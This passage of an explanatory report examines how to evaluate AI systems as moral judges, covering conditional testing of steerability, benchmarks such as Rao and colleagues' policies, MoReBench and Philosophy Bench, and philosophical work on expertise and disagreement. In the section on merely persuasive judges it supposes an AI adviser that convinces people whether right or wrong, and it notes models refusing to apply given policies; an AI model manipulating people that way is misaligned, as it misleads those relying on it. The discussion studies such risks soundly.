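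General criteria give the grader more room for this. One of the rewritten criteria concerns a person who may be having a panic attack or may have taken contaminated drugs. The grader must check whether the answer "appropriately weighs" calming techniques against the chance of a medical emergency. To judge what is appropriate, it has to apply some standard of its own. The philosopher had made that decision openly in the rubric, but now a model makes it within a yes-or-no response.

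Observers can still make some comparisons without agreeing on the weights. If one answer satisfies every criterion that another does, plus at least one more, it gets a higher score under any set of weights. In the bear hunt example, an answer that discussed both the bear's suffering and the local custom, and met the other two criteria, would outscore both existing answers whether the vegetarian or the hunter graded them. But each existing answer contains something the other lacks, so nobody can use the rubric to rank them without first deciding whether the bear's suffering or the custom matters more.

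## Can a judge be tested on a moral standard it is told to apply?

The vegetarian and the hunter disagree about how much the bear's suffering matters, but they can agree on an answer to use in a test. They tell a judge to assume that an animal's suffering counts for more than a local custom, and ask whether the hunt is wrong. The hunter thinks this is a bad assumption, but he can still see that the hunt is wrong if it holds, and that a judge who calls the hunt permissible has made a mistake.

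In *conditional testing*, the observer fixes the moral standard in advance and checks only whether the judge's verdict follows from it. This measures steerability, the judge's ability to apply a standard it is given. Language models can be good at this when the standard is specific, but supporters of a vague standard often disagree about what follows from it.

Conditional testing can correct the ranking in the earlier example, where the vegetarian gave 0.68 to a careful system with the hunter's values and 0.80 to a careless system with the vegetarian's values. Suppose the vegetarian writes down their standard and tells both systems to apply it to the 1,000 cases. If both make errors at their usual rates, the careful system scores 0.95 and the careless one still scores 0.80.

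The careful system might sometimes fall back on its own values. If it does so in a share d of cases, spread evenly, it scores

0.95(1 − d) + 0.68d

With d at 0.2, this is about 0.90. The careful system scores lower than the careless one only if it ignores the instruction in more than about 56% of cases. To estimate d, an observer can have the same system apply the hunter's standard. Falling back on its own values does not lower its score there, so the difference between the two scores shows how strongly those values influence its answers.

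### Moral policies in a prompt

Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, built an early test of this kind to support their view that a general-purpose model shouldn't come with a particular set of moral values. Their reason is that people in many cultures will use it for many purposes. A model trained to end any rude conversation, for example, would be useless for customer service. They want models that reason well from whatever values an application's developer or user supplies.

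Their main example is about Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper after her friend Aisha fell ill. Aisha wants to be first author because it would help her get into a PhD programme. ChatGPT said that Monica should remain first author. When the researchers added that Monica values other people's well-being more than her professional responsibilities, ChatGPT conceded that she might consider giving up first authorship, but continued to argue that she should keep it.

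Rao and colleagues call a ranking of moral principles a *policy*, and a verdict *ethically consistent* if it validly resolves the case under that policy. If the policy doesn't settle the case, the model should reply that it can't decide. A policy can be more or less specific:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 2 (abstract) | Loyalty matters more than impartiality |
| 1 | Loyalty to a friend matters more than professional impartiality |
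| 0 (specific) | Loyalty to Aisha matters more than the norms of scientific publishing |

Applying the level 0 policy takes little more than reading comprehension, but at level 2 the judge has to work out what loyalty and impartiality each require of Monica.

The researchers used four dilemmas, including Monica's and Heinz's. For each, they wrote nine policies, covering three levels and three ethical theories: *deontology*, which judges acts by duties and rules, *consequentialism*, which judges them by their results, and *virtue ethics*, which starts from good character. They also wrote a reversed version of every policy, which made 72 combinations of dilemma and policy, and showed each combination with the answer options in six orders. Because of the reversals, a model that gives the same verdict regardless of the policy gets only about half the answers right.

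The table shows how often five OpenAI models matched the researchers' answer key, averaged over the three kinds of theory.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52% | 54% | 53% | 53% |
| text-davinci-002 | 85% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 68% | 73% | 63% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | 93% |

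GPT-3 rarely changed its verdict when given a policy. ChatGPT did worse than text-davinci-003, and the researchers suspect that heavy training towards particular values had made it rigid. That is possible, but the two models also differed in other ways.

Rao and colleagues describe GPT-4 as a nearly perfect ethical reasoner, but five human annotators each matched the answer key in only 45 to 51 of the 72 combinations, and their majority verdict matched it in 58, or 81%. GPT-4 may have reasoned better than the annotators or interpreted the policies more like the researchers did. The researchers wrote both the policies and the key, and acknowledge that they belong to an ethnically homogeneous group.

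The key also never gives "can't decide" as the right answer, even for the level 2 policies, which the researchers call slightly ambiguous. A model therefore loses a point when it correctly answers that a policy doesn't settle the case.

### Rajesh and his neighbours

All five models had trouble with a dilemma set in an Indian village. Rajesh, who eats meat, can live near his work if he deceives his neighbours, or live farther away and respect their cultural beliefs. When the policy came from virtue ethics, together they matched the answer key only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

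Even GPT-4 had trouble applying one of the most specific policies, under which Rajesh puts compassion for his neighbours' beliefs above justice. Its answer was still that he should take the house, on the grounds that he could keep eating meat while respecting those beliefs.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the models favour Western values such as individualism and self-expression over community and tradition. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of the four dilemmas, Rajesh's, sets community values against individual ones. GPT-4 may also have misunderstood why the neighbours would object. Its answer is an error under either explanation, because it was given a standard and didn't apply it. An ordinary agreement rate wouldn't show whether the answer came from a difference in values or from an error.

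### Five ethical theories

The part of MoReBench on named ethical theories has 30 cases for each of five theories. Philosophers wrote each case's criteria only from the point of view of its theory. The researchers tested the same 14 models from 2025.

| Theory | Question it asks about an act | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the same principle? | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Does it produce the most happiness in total? | 64.8 |
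| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Would self-interested people agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 |

Under the fifth theory, Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Scores for this theory ranged from 41.3 to 72.

The researchers suggest that models did best on the theories of Kant and Bentham because academics write about them so often, or because of how companies train models on people's preferences. But each theory had its own cases and criteria, so the criteria for virtue ethics may have been harder to satisfy. A judge applying utilitarianism knows fairly clearly what to look for, whereas two followers of Aristotle could write quite different lists of criteria for the same case.

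Scores differed more between models than between theories. For virtue ethics, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.9. Something other than moral reasoning probably explains part of this gap, because the researchers mainly graded thinking traces, and companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of these. In Zhu and Lazar's tests on MoReBench's main cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary answers scored higher than GPT-5.4's.

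### Predicting people and applying principles

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, August 2026) argues that tests of moral reasoning often confuse two tasks. The first, which it calls the *moral value problem*, is to predict the distribution P(j | q, π) of the judgements j that people in a population π would make about a question q. The second, the *moral norm problem*, is to take a question and a moral theory and produce a judgement, with a valid derivation of it from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case.

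Someone can be good at judging what people approve of and bad at working out what a moral theory implies, or the reverse. A pollster might know that 70% of a village approves of the bear hunt without knowing what utilitarianism implies about it. A utilitarian philosopher might have a sound argument that the hunt is wrong and be surprised by the poll.

Kierans and colleagues mainly criticize tests based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. The theory describes what people care about, but doesn't specify what they should do when those concerns conflict. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both care a great deal about harm and still disagree about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. The utilitarian compares the number of deaths, while the Kantian refuses to use the man merely as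 a means. A high score for care therefore doesn't show that a model can apply either theory.

They give the LLM Ethics Benchmark, by Jiao and colleagues, as an example. It defines moral reasoning partly as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scores models by how they respond to the moral foundations. The criticism is fair when applied to what people infer from such tests. The tests can still be useful, since a developer may well want to know whether a model's answers reflect what its users care about.

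Tests of the norm problem are also limited, as Kierans and colleagues admit, because nobody has compiled a shared account of what each theory implies in particular cases. Each benchmark therefore uses its own version of consequentialism, and a model might pass one benchmark and fail another. None of the nine benchmarks the researchers compared met all their criteria. They want experts in several ethical traditions to build common datasets.

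Scoring a derivation is difficult even with an agreed reference. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a test of whether models could identify the premises and conclusions of moral arguments. Sometimes a model split one conclusion into two, and the automated grader gave it zero because neither half matched the reference answer, although the two halves together were correct. The researchers attribute such failures to the answer's format. They also ran follow-up tests on five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

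### When a model shifts its ethics

Philosophy Bench (2026), by Benedict Brady and Matt Mandel, tests models with 100 scenarios from everyday work. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to get around the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, three models vote on whether each response leans towards duty or outcomes.

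Without special instructions, the models behaved very differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests that would break a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out requests that other models refused.

The researchers also instructed the models to favour duties or outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most. In every model family, instructions to think in terms of duty made models much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, while instructions to focus on outcomes had a weaker effect.

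One reason may be that duty is easier to follow in these scenarios. A model can respect the rules on customer data just by refusing, whereas a consequentialist has to work out the effects of a leak. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, which may make refusals easier to elicit. Gemini refused more often after moral instructions of either kind, so some of its shift may come from general caution.

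A shift in the expected direction also doesn't show that a model has applied the theory correctly. A model might learn that "consequentialist" means "say yes", and shift a long way without weighing any consequences. A model might also apply the theory well without changing its behaviour. A good consequentialist might refuse to hand over the customer data because a leak would do more harm than a missed deadline, and a model given consequentialist instructions could keep refusing for that reason.

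### According to Christianity

Religious organisations have begun to test AI systems against their own standards. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 79 for general human flourishing and 61 for a Christian worldview in its *FAI Insights Report* (2026). Four other models also scored 14 to 16 points lower on the Christian standard. These models might lack knowledge of Christianity, or they might have that knowledge and answer from other values. The Christian test might also be harder.

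Asking each question with and without the standard gives a clearer result. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, tested 46 models this way for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant network. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully consents, and also whether it is wrong *in Christianity*.

The average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without the reference to Christianity and 3.9 with it, so naming the standard recovered 1.6 of the 2.7 points the models had lost by default. Most of that 1.6 probably reflects a difference between the models' default values and the graders' values, because a model that didn't know the standard couldn't have recovered the points just by reading the word "Christianity".

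Some of the improvement may come from how directly the models answered. Graham and Noble complain that models tend to answer basic ethical questions by surveying different views. Naming one tradition lets a model skip the survey, which could raise its score even if its values already matched the graders'.

The remaining 1.1 points are harder to interpret. Models may have misunderstood Christian ethics, or their default values may have influenced the answer, as GPT-4's seemed to do with Rajesh. They may also have described a form of Christianity that the graders don't share.

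Graham and Noble say they don't expect secular companies' models to give Christian answers unless asked, and that they are interested in the size of the gap. This is a sensible way for any community to read its own test. An evangelical school that wants a tutor on Christian ethics should look mainly at the score with the standard named. Parents who worry about what their children will hear when they don't mention religion should look at the default score.

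### When followers of a standard disagree

"According to Christianity" can refer to more than one standard. A Catholic priest and many Protestant pastors would disagree about whether remarriage after divorce is adultery, though each would be answering according to Christianity. If the graders are Protestants, a model that gives the Catholic answer may lose points because the graders' values differ from those of other Christians.

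A model can also be too confident that there is a single Christian answer. In a small, informal test, *Deep Dive Report* (2025) asked four models about questions that divide Christian denominations. Three of the models were at least 95% certain on matters that Christians have debated for 500 years. The testers declined to score the answers, which was reasonable because any score would have required them to take a side.

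Secular theories have the same problem. Two utilitarians can agree that the bear's pain counts and still disagree about how to weigh it against the villagers' enjoyment of the hunt. Rao and colleagues cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that consistent values can still lead to dilemmas, and that resolving one requires a new value judgement within the existing framework. On that view, a judge facing a hard case has to make a value judgement that its standard doesn't supply, and whoever scores its answer will have an opinion about which judgement it should have made.

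An observer can avoid the dispute by making the standard more specific. If the vegetarian replaced "minimise suffering" with "never kill an animal unless it threatens a person", the hunter would agree about what follows for the hunt. But the judge would then have almost nothing to decide, as with the policy that names Aisha. Observers can be surest of the correct answers when the instructions require the least moral judgement.

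### The interpreter and the moral agent

An atheist who has studied Catholic church law for thirty years may know better than most priests what it requires. Her knowledge doesn't show that she is a good Catholic or that her own moral views are sound. A model that argues well from Kant in one conversation and from Bentham in the next shows the same kind of skill. It may still lack moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense, since it may respond to the bear's pain only because its instructions mention that pain.

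The model may still have a standard of its own. A philosophy teacher can explain theories she rejects, and Claude's behaviour in Philosophy Bench suggests that some models have moral tendencies that persist when a user wants something else. A conditional test isn't designed to find these tendencies. It penalises a model whose own values influence its answers, so a model with no values has an advantage.

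Low steerability can therefore have different causes. GPT-3 kept giving the same verdict because it barely responded to the policy. Another model might interpret a policy correctly but refuse to follow it. Rao and colleagues would accept limiting steerability by training models to follow a few broad values that the community shares.

Testers can separate a system's understanding of a standard from its willingness to apply it by testing each separately. Suppose the hospital tells a system to give kidneys to the richest patients first. The testers could ask which patient the policy favours, then ask the system to make the allocation. If it names the right patient but refuses to allocate the kidney, it has passed the test of interpretation, and the hunter and the vegetarian can both confirm that. Whether they count the refusal for or against the system depends on what they think of the policy.

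## Can an observer recognise a better moral judge without relying on their own moral views?

An observer can recognise some bad moral judges without relying on their own moral views, because a judge may get its facts wrong, contradict itself or benefit from its verdicts. Picking out a better judge is much harder because moral expertise, unlike expertise in most fields, doesn't eventually produce results that anyone can check. The observer therefore has to start from some moral views of their own, and the more a judge's views differ from those, the less basis the observer has for assessing the judge.

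Suppose a town councillor has to vote on whether to allow a bear hunt. She has no opinion about hunting, so she asks two AI advisers. One says the hunt is wrong and the other says it is permissible. She wants to know which is the better judge.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice, like the councillor, has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust the ones she has. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can also find true answers to new questions about it. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

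| Evidence | What the councillor could look at |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each adviser can answer the other's objections |
| Agreement from other experts | How many other advisers share each verdict |
| Ratings and credentials | Whether ethicists recommend either adviser |
| Interests and biases | Whether a hunting company or an animal charity paid for either adviser |
| Track record | How often each adviser has been right before |

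Goldman thinks the councillor can learn something from how the debate goes, even if she can't assess the arguments themselves. If one adviser answers every objection and its rival never manages to, that adviser probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. This is a bigger problem with language models, which can write a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds.

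Counting experts helps only if they think for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru says that the hunt is wrong, and the councillor thinks he gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever verdict that is. He is then four times as likely to condemn the hunt if it is wrong as if it is permissible (0.8 / 0.2). When a second person agrees with him, the councillor should multiply this ratio by

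P(second person agrees | guru is right) / P(second person agrees | guru is mistaken)

An independent person who is equally reliable agrees with the guru 80% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is mistaken, so their agreement multiplies the ratio by 4, from 4 to 16. A follower agrees with the guru either way, so the ratio stays at 4 however many followers he has. It also stays at 4 when the person agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if they are as likely to agree when he is mistaken as when he is right.

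Five chatbots that learned from much the same text may all condemn the hunt. To know how strongly their agreement supports that verdict, the councillor would need to know how often they make the same mistakes, and in ethics she can't find that out without first deciding which verdicts are mistaken.

Credentials also depend on agreement. Goldman explains that an institution certifies people who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as the basic facts. In ethics, people disagree even about what a credential should require. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that a moral expert must know moral theory. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, by ethicists who advise on medical cases, holds that their competence doesn't depend on whether they share a correct theory. Even someone who knows every argument about hunting can reach the wrong conclusion, and Goldman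 would call that person an expert only in a weak sense.

Evidence about interests works better. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The councillor can sensibly trust an adviser less if a hunting company paid for it. But having an interest in a verdict doesn't make the verdict wrong. Enslaved people had the greatest interest in ending slavery, and they were right that it should end. An adviser with nothing to gain can also have terrible values.

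Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person has special knowledge. Similarly, people who can't repair a car can tell whether a mechanic has repaired it.

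### The credentials problem

The townspeople will never be able to look up and see that the hunt was wrong. In 2007, Michael Cholbi used this difference to argue that people who need moral experts can't find them. According to Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Cholbi argues that moral experts show their expertise by giving good moral advice, and that recognising such advice takes moral insight. Anyone with the insight to identify the experts therefore doesn't need them. Cholbi calls this the *credentials problem*. The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes the related point that there is no moral equivalent of an eye exam.

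Outsiders can often check a field indirectly. They can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. They can trust particle physicists because nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and build reactors that work. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders can neither test it nor connect it to another field they can test. He thinks ethics is a likely example.

If an adviser's users have fewer quarrels and fewer regrets, it probably understands people well. But what happens to its users is an incomplete moral track record, because advice can be good for the person who takes it and bad for somebody else. If the adviser approved the hunt and everyone in the town was happier for it, the councillor still wouldn't know whether it had given enough weight to the bear.

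Nguyen thinks Cholbi's conclusion is too pessimistic because Cholbi treats people as either complete novices or experts who need no help. Most people know something about right and wrong but could use advice. Nguyen imagines a friend, Samantha, who almost always agrees with him in the end but takes moments to reach conclusions that take him a month. He can reasonably rely on her when he has to decide quickly what to do about a student's plagiarism. Another friend, Jed, shares most of his moral judgements but is better at noticing when a joke or costume is racially insensitive. Nguyen can trust Jed about a costume even if he can't see the problem himself.

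So people can recognise someone as a better moral judge than they are. But in both examples, Nguyen first came to trust the friend because they agreed about so much else. A Ku Klux Klan member who chose an adviser this way would probably pick a bad one, who would make his views worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and points out that people can get trapped in one without being lazy or dishonest.

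Nguyen also distinguishes Cholbi's question from McGrath's. Cholbi asks whether one person can find a moral expert for themselves. McGrath wants an independent check that could settle disputes, so both sides would have to accept it. Nguyen thinks no such check is possible if ethics is a cognitive island and people disagree about it deeply. The hunter might therefore have good reasons to trust an AI adviser but be unable to convince the vegetarian, because those reasons include his own views about animals.

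### Setting the disputed question aside

Observers should place some limit on how they use their own views. If the hunter says that any adviser who condemns the hunt must be a bad judge because the hunt is permissible, he assumes that he is right about the question in dispute.

David Christensen proposed a principle to prevent this, which *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) calls *Independence*. Under this principle, when someone disagrees with you about a claim, you shouldn't judge their reliability using your belief in that claim or the reasoning that led you to it. Suppose two friends who have been right equally often in the past are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each of them owes $43, and the other gets $49. The friend who got $43 can't reasonably say, "The answer is $43, so you must have made the mistake."

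*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) shows how you could conclude that you are a better judge than someone else without checking any answers. Suppose you begin by thinking that you and a friend are equally good judges, but each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that she is wrong. After 100 disagreements, you will think that she was wrong in about 70 of them, and so that you are the better judge. An observer who scores a judge by its agreement with their own verdicts reasons in the same way, but assumes the judge is wrong every time they disagree.

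Elga therefore defends the *equal weight view*. On this view, when someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be before either of you considered the question. If you thought you were equally good judges, your confidence should be 50%.

This seems sensible for restaurant bills, but it appears to require far too much in ethics and politics. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about abortion, so it would seem to follow that nobody should have an opinion about it.

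Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is herself. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require Ann to give up her opinion.

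This looks like marking Beth down for disagreeing. Ann no longer uses her own answer about abortion, but she still uses her own answers to the related questions, so she is in effect calculating an agreement rate on a different set of cases.

Elga considers the objection that Ann should treat all the connected questions as one big dispute and set aside her views on all of them. He answers that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Similarly, she would have no definite opinion of a film star if she set aside her belief that the Earth exists, because too many of her other beliefs depend on it.

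Ann may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but this doesn't help unless she also knows whether people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at ethics. Her opinion about that depends on her ethical and political views. The same problem applies to an AI adviser with excellent scores in physics and programming. If the hunter sets aside everything he believes about animals, rights and tradition, he can still read the scores, but he can't tell what they imply about the adviser's judgement of the hunt.

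Setting a dispute aside works better when the dispute is small. Two vegetarians might disagree only about whether a farmer may shoot a bear that keeps killing sheep. They can ignore that question and still have plenty of shared moral views by which to assess each other. Elga thinks people in this position should take each other's disagreement more seriously than most people do. The principle is therefore less useful when people's values differ, which is when an observer who wants to separate competence from agreement needs it most.

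To apply this to more extreme cases, Vavova asks readers to imagine disagreeing about abortion with someone who shares all their other moral views, and then with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with them about every moral question. In her view, only the first disagreement should make readers doubt themselves, because they have good independent grounds for thinking that the first person is reliable and no such grounds for Clarisse.

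Vavova thinks you have to change your mind only if you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right as you are. Someone might object that knowing too little about Clarisse's reliability isn't enough to dismiss her, and that you may also need independent evidence that you are the better judge. Vavova thinks this demands too much. If someone disagreed with you about everything, you would have no undisputed evidence left, and you would have to give up all your beliefs.

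This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't give an evaluator a score to report. Vavova argues that you can't compare your reliability with that of people with whom you share no common ground. If the hunter shares no moral views with an AI adviser, he should leave its score blank, but a test that uses his answers as the key will give it a low score.

Other philosophers think observers can rely on their own judgement even when it is in dispute. David Enoch argued in 2010 that people can't treat their own judgement as one measuring instrument among many, because they have to use it to assess all the others. On his view, if the hunter believes an adviser's verdict is false, he may count that against the adviser, and his reason is that the verdict is false rather than that he disagrees with it.

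Enoch is right that nobody can assess evidence without using their own judgement. But the vegetarian can use hers too, so the adviser that condemns the hunt will go down in the hunter's opinion and up in hers. Even if both are being reasonable, they won't agree on a score. *Persistent disagreement* adds that people who can easily dismiss an equally capable opponent lose a reason to look for their own mistakes.

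### Checks that both sides can accept

The hunter and the vegetarian can still agree on several partial checks, starting with the facts. Vavova notes that some moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* gives medical examples, such as whether a patient is in pain or can make her own decisions. If an AI adviser approves the hunt on the grounds that the bear population is growing, but the population is shrinking, both observers can mark it down.

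Knowing the facts isn't enough to make someone a good moral judge, though. A slave trader may have known more about conditions on the ships than many of the people who campaigned against the trade.

Observers can also check whether an adviser's conclusion follows from its premises. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) discusses an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines you wake up in a hospital connected to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may unplug yourself. Thomson used this judgment to argue that a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus has a full right to life.

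Someone who has no opinion about the violinist can still learn that if unplugging him is permissible, then so is abortion. But an opponent of abortion can accept the same connection and conclude that unplugging the violinist must be wrong too. An observer who checks only the logic should find no fault in either person's reasoning.

A third possibility is to test judges on cases that all the observers consider clear. *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion* (Gert, 2010) gives the example of whether it is acceptable to torture a person for the enjoyment of sadists. In the model from earlier in this report, the vegetarian and the hunter agree on 700 of 1,000 cases. If they score the systems on only those 700, both will find that the careful system is right 95% of the time and the careless one 80% of the time. The vegetarian will now rank the careful system first, even though it has the hunter's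 values.

This is a big improvement on scoring all 1,000 cases, and it needs no statistics. It assumes that both systems are as careful on the clear cases as on the contested ones. The bigger limitation, as with the ETHICS dataset, is that clear cases reveal little about contested ones. Nguyen trusted Jed about the costume because Jed had been right about so much else. If the vegetarian trusted the careful system for the same reason, she would rely on a judge that gives the hunter's verdict on most of the cases where she and the hunter disagree.

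Gert criticises a similar leap in philosophy. He thinks some philosophers assume that even the most controversial moral questions must have one correct answer because some moral questions obviously do. Clear cases can also mislead everyone, as they would in the town of slaveholders mentioned earlier.

### The judge who is merely persuasive

The councillor might decide to trust whichever adviser convinces her after careful thought. Nguyen describes an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging Nguyen's settled opinions with new arguments. After thinking them over, Nguyen usually finds them better than his own and changes his mind. He concludes that Scott is probably the better judge. Scott disagreed with him at first, so this seems to be a way of recognising competence without rewarding agreement.

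But a clever manipulator could produce the same experience. Suppose an adviser convinces the councillor in 90% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. If it convinces her about the hunt, she should multiply the odds that it is right by three. A more skilful persuader might convince her 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She would feel just as convinced, but that would not be evidence that the persuader was right.

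She could look for this kind of persuader by having the same AI argue to half the council that the hunt is wrong and to the other half that it is permissible. If both halves end up convinced, she shouldn't put much weight on being convinced herself. If the AI only succeeds in arguing that the hunt is wrong, the result would be harder to interpret, because the arguments on that side may be better or the councillors may already have been leaning that way.

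Persuasion is more trustworthy when an adviser points out something that the observer can check. Nguyen's friend Xiu shows him details in works of art that he had missed but can then see for himself. An AI adviser might similarly tell the hunter that the bear has cubs. If he already thinks that hunters shouldn't shoot a mother with cubs, he can confirm the fact, change his verdict, and credit the adviser with noticing what he missed.

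In this case, the hunter has found a judge that applies his own moral standard better than he does. Recognising a judge with a better standard is harder. The adviser might lead him to a better standard in small steps, each of which seems right to him once he has accepted the one before. But a bad adviser could lead him to a worse standard in the same way, and he would approve of each of those steps too.

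### A judge who is better than everyone who scores it

Benjamin Lay, an English-born Quaker, moved to Pennsylvania in the 1730s, when many leading Quakers there owned slaves. He had seen slavery in Barbados and thought it was a terrible sin. At a Quaker meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the people nearby with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. Lay also refused to eat meat and campaigned against drinking tea.

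If Lay's neighbours had scored his moral verdicts against their own, they would have counted slavery, meat and tea as three disagreements. They could not have told from the score which of his verdicts they should learn from.

A made-up example shows how badly an agreement rate can mislead in this situation. The next section examines its assumption that moral questions have correct answers. Suppose a group of observers gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A reformer gets those 20 right but gets 5 others wrong. An imitator gives the same answers as the observers. A confused judge makes the observers' 20 mistakes and 25 more.

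| | Correct answers | Agreement with the observers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer | 95 | 75 |
| Imitator | 80 | 100 |
| Confused judge | 55 | 75 |

The observers rank the imitator first and can't distinguish the reformer from the confused judge. The reformer disagrees with the observers 25 times and is right in 20 of those cases.

Some of the partial checks could have helped Lay's neighbours. He appealed to beliefs they already held, such as that all people are equal before God and that violence is wrong. They could have asked whether these beliefs were compatible with owning slaves. But his behaviour made him easy to dismiss, and many of the people assessing him profited from slavery. Checking the experts for bias, as Goldman's novice does, would have missed this more serious bias in the observers.

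In 1758, the year before Lay died, the Philadelphia Quakers decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. We can now easily see that Lay was a better judge of slavery than his neighbours, partly because we agree with him. A modern vegetarian may think Lay was also ahead of his time on meat, while a hunter may think he was just eccentric.

Hindsight isn't an independent check either. Elga applies the equal weight view to people's own past opinions as well as to other people's. Someone who has had a religious conversion, for example, will think their former self was wrong about many connected questions, and so will give that self's opinion little weight. A society that had changed its values would view its old ones in much the same way, whether a wise reformer or a skilful manipulator had changed them.

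An AI system that judged better than all its evaluators would pose the same problem as Lay, and researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face it too. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. The large models often became more accurate than the small ones, which suggests that a system can sometimes outperform a flawed teacher. But Burns and colleagues could tell because they had the correct answers to check both models against. Someone who had only the small model's answers would have counted every improvement as a mistake.

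An evaluator who doesn't have the correct answers can at least investigate each disagreement before counting it as a failure. They can ask the AI which fact or principle its verdict depends on, check the fact, and see whether the observers still hold their original view after thinking about the principle. This would be slow and would sometimes reward a judge that was persuasive but wrong. It would also have given Lay's neighbours, many of whom came to agree with him about slavery over the next twenty years while most kept drinking tea, a reason to assess those two claims separately.

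## Is there moral competence apart from every observer's standard?

It depends on what makes a moral verdict correct, and philosophers disagree about that. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a judge could be competent while disagreeing with every observer. If correctness always depends on somebody's standard, so does competence. On either view, a judge probably has to share some moral views with other people for its verdicts to count as moral, but this doesn't mean it has to agree with the particular person who scores it.

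The example of the reformer in the previous section rests on the assumption that moral questions have correct answers. Four well-known theories differ about what could make an answer correct.

| Theory | What makes a verdict correct | Could everyone be wrong about a case? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that don't depend on what people think | Yes |
| Ideal observer theory | The reaction of a fully informed and impartial observer | Yes, if no real person is informed and impartial enough |
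| Relativism | The standard of some person or group | Only if they misapply their own standards |
| Expressivism | Nothing outside morality; to call a verdict correct is to endorse it | Yes, but saying so is itself a moral stance |

### Realism and the ideal observer

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, describe moral realism as the view that moral facts exist and are largely independent of human attitudes, agreements and conventions. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay defending realism, holds that torturing infants for fun is wrong "even if everyone disagreed".

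For a realist, a competent judge is a bit like a good thermometer. Its verdicts match the moral facts, and they do so reliably, in new cases as well as familiar ones. An agreement rate measures this only if the observer is a good thermometer too. Suppose the observer is right with probability a and the judge with probability c, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

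A = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the observer is right in only 40% of cases, a judge that is right in 90% of cases scores 0.42, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.50. When observers are wrong more often than right, better judges get lower scores. Realism allows for this but gives us no way to find out whether it has happened, which is the credentials problem again.

Ideal observer theory defines right acts by the approval of an imaginary person instead of by independent moral facts. Roderick Firth set out the best-known version in 1952. According to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's ideal observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If the observer also had to know which acts are right, the definition would be circular, because a right act would be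 one approved by somebody who knows that it is right.

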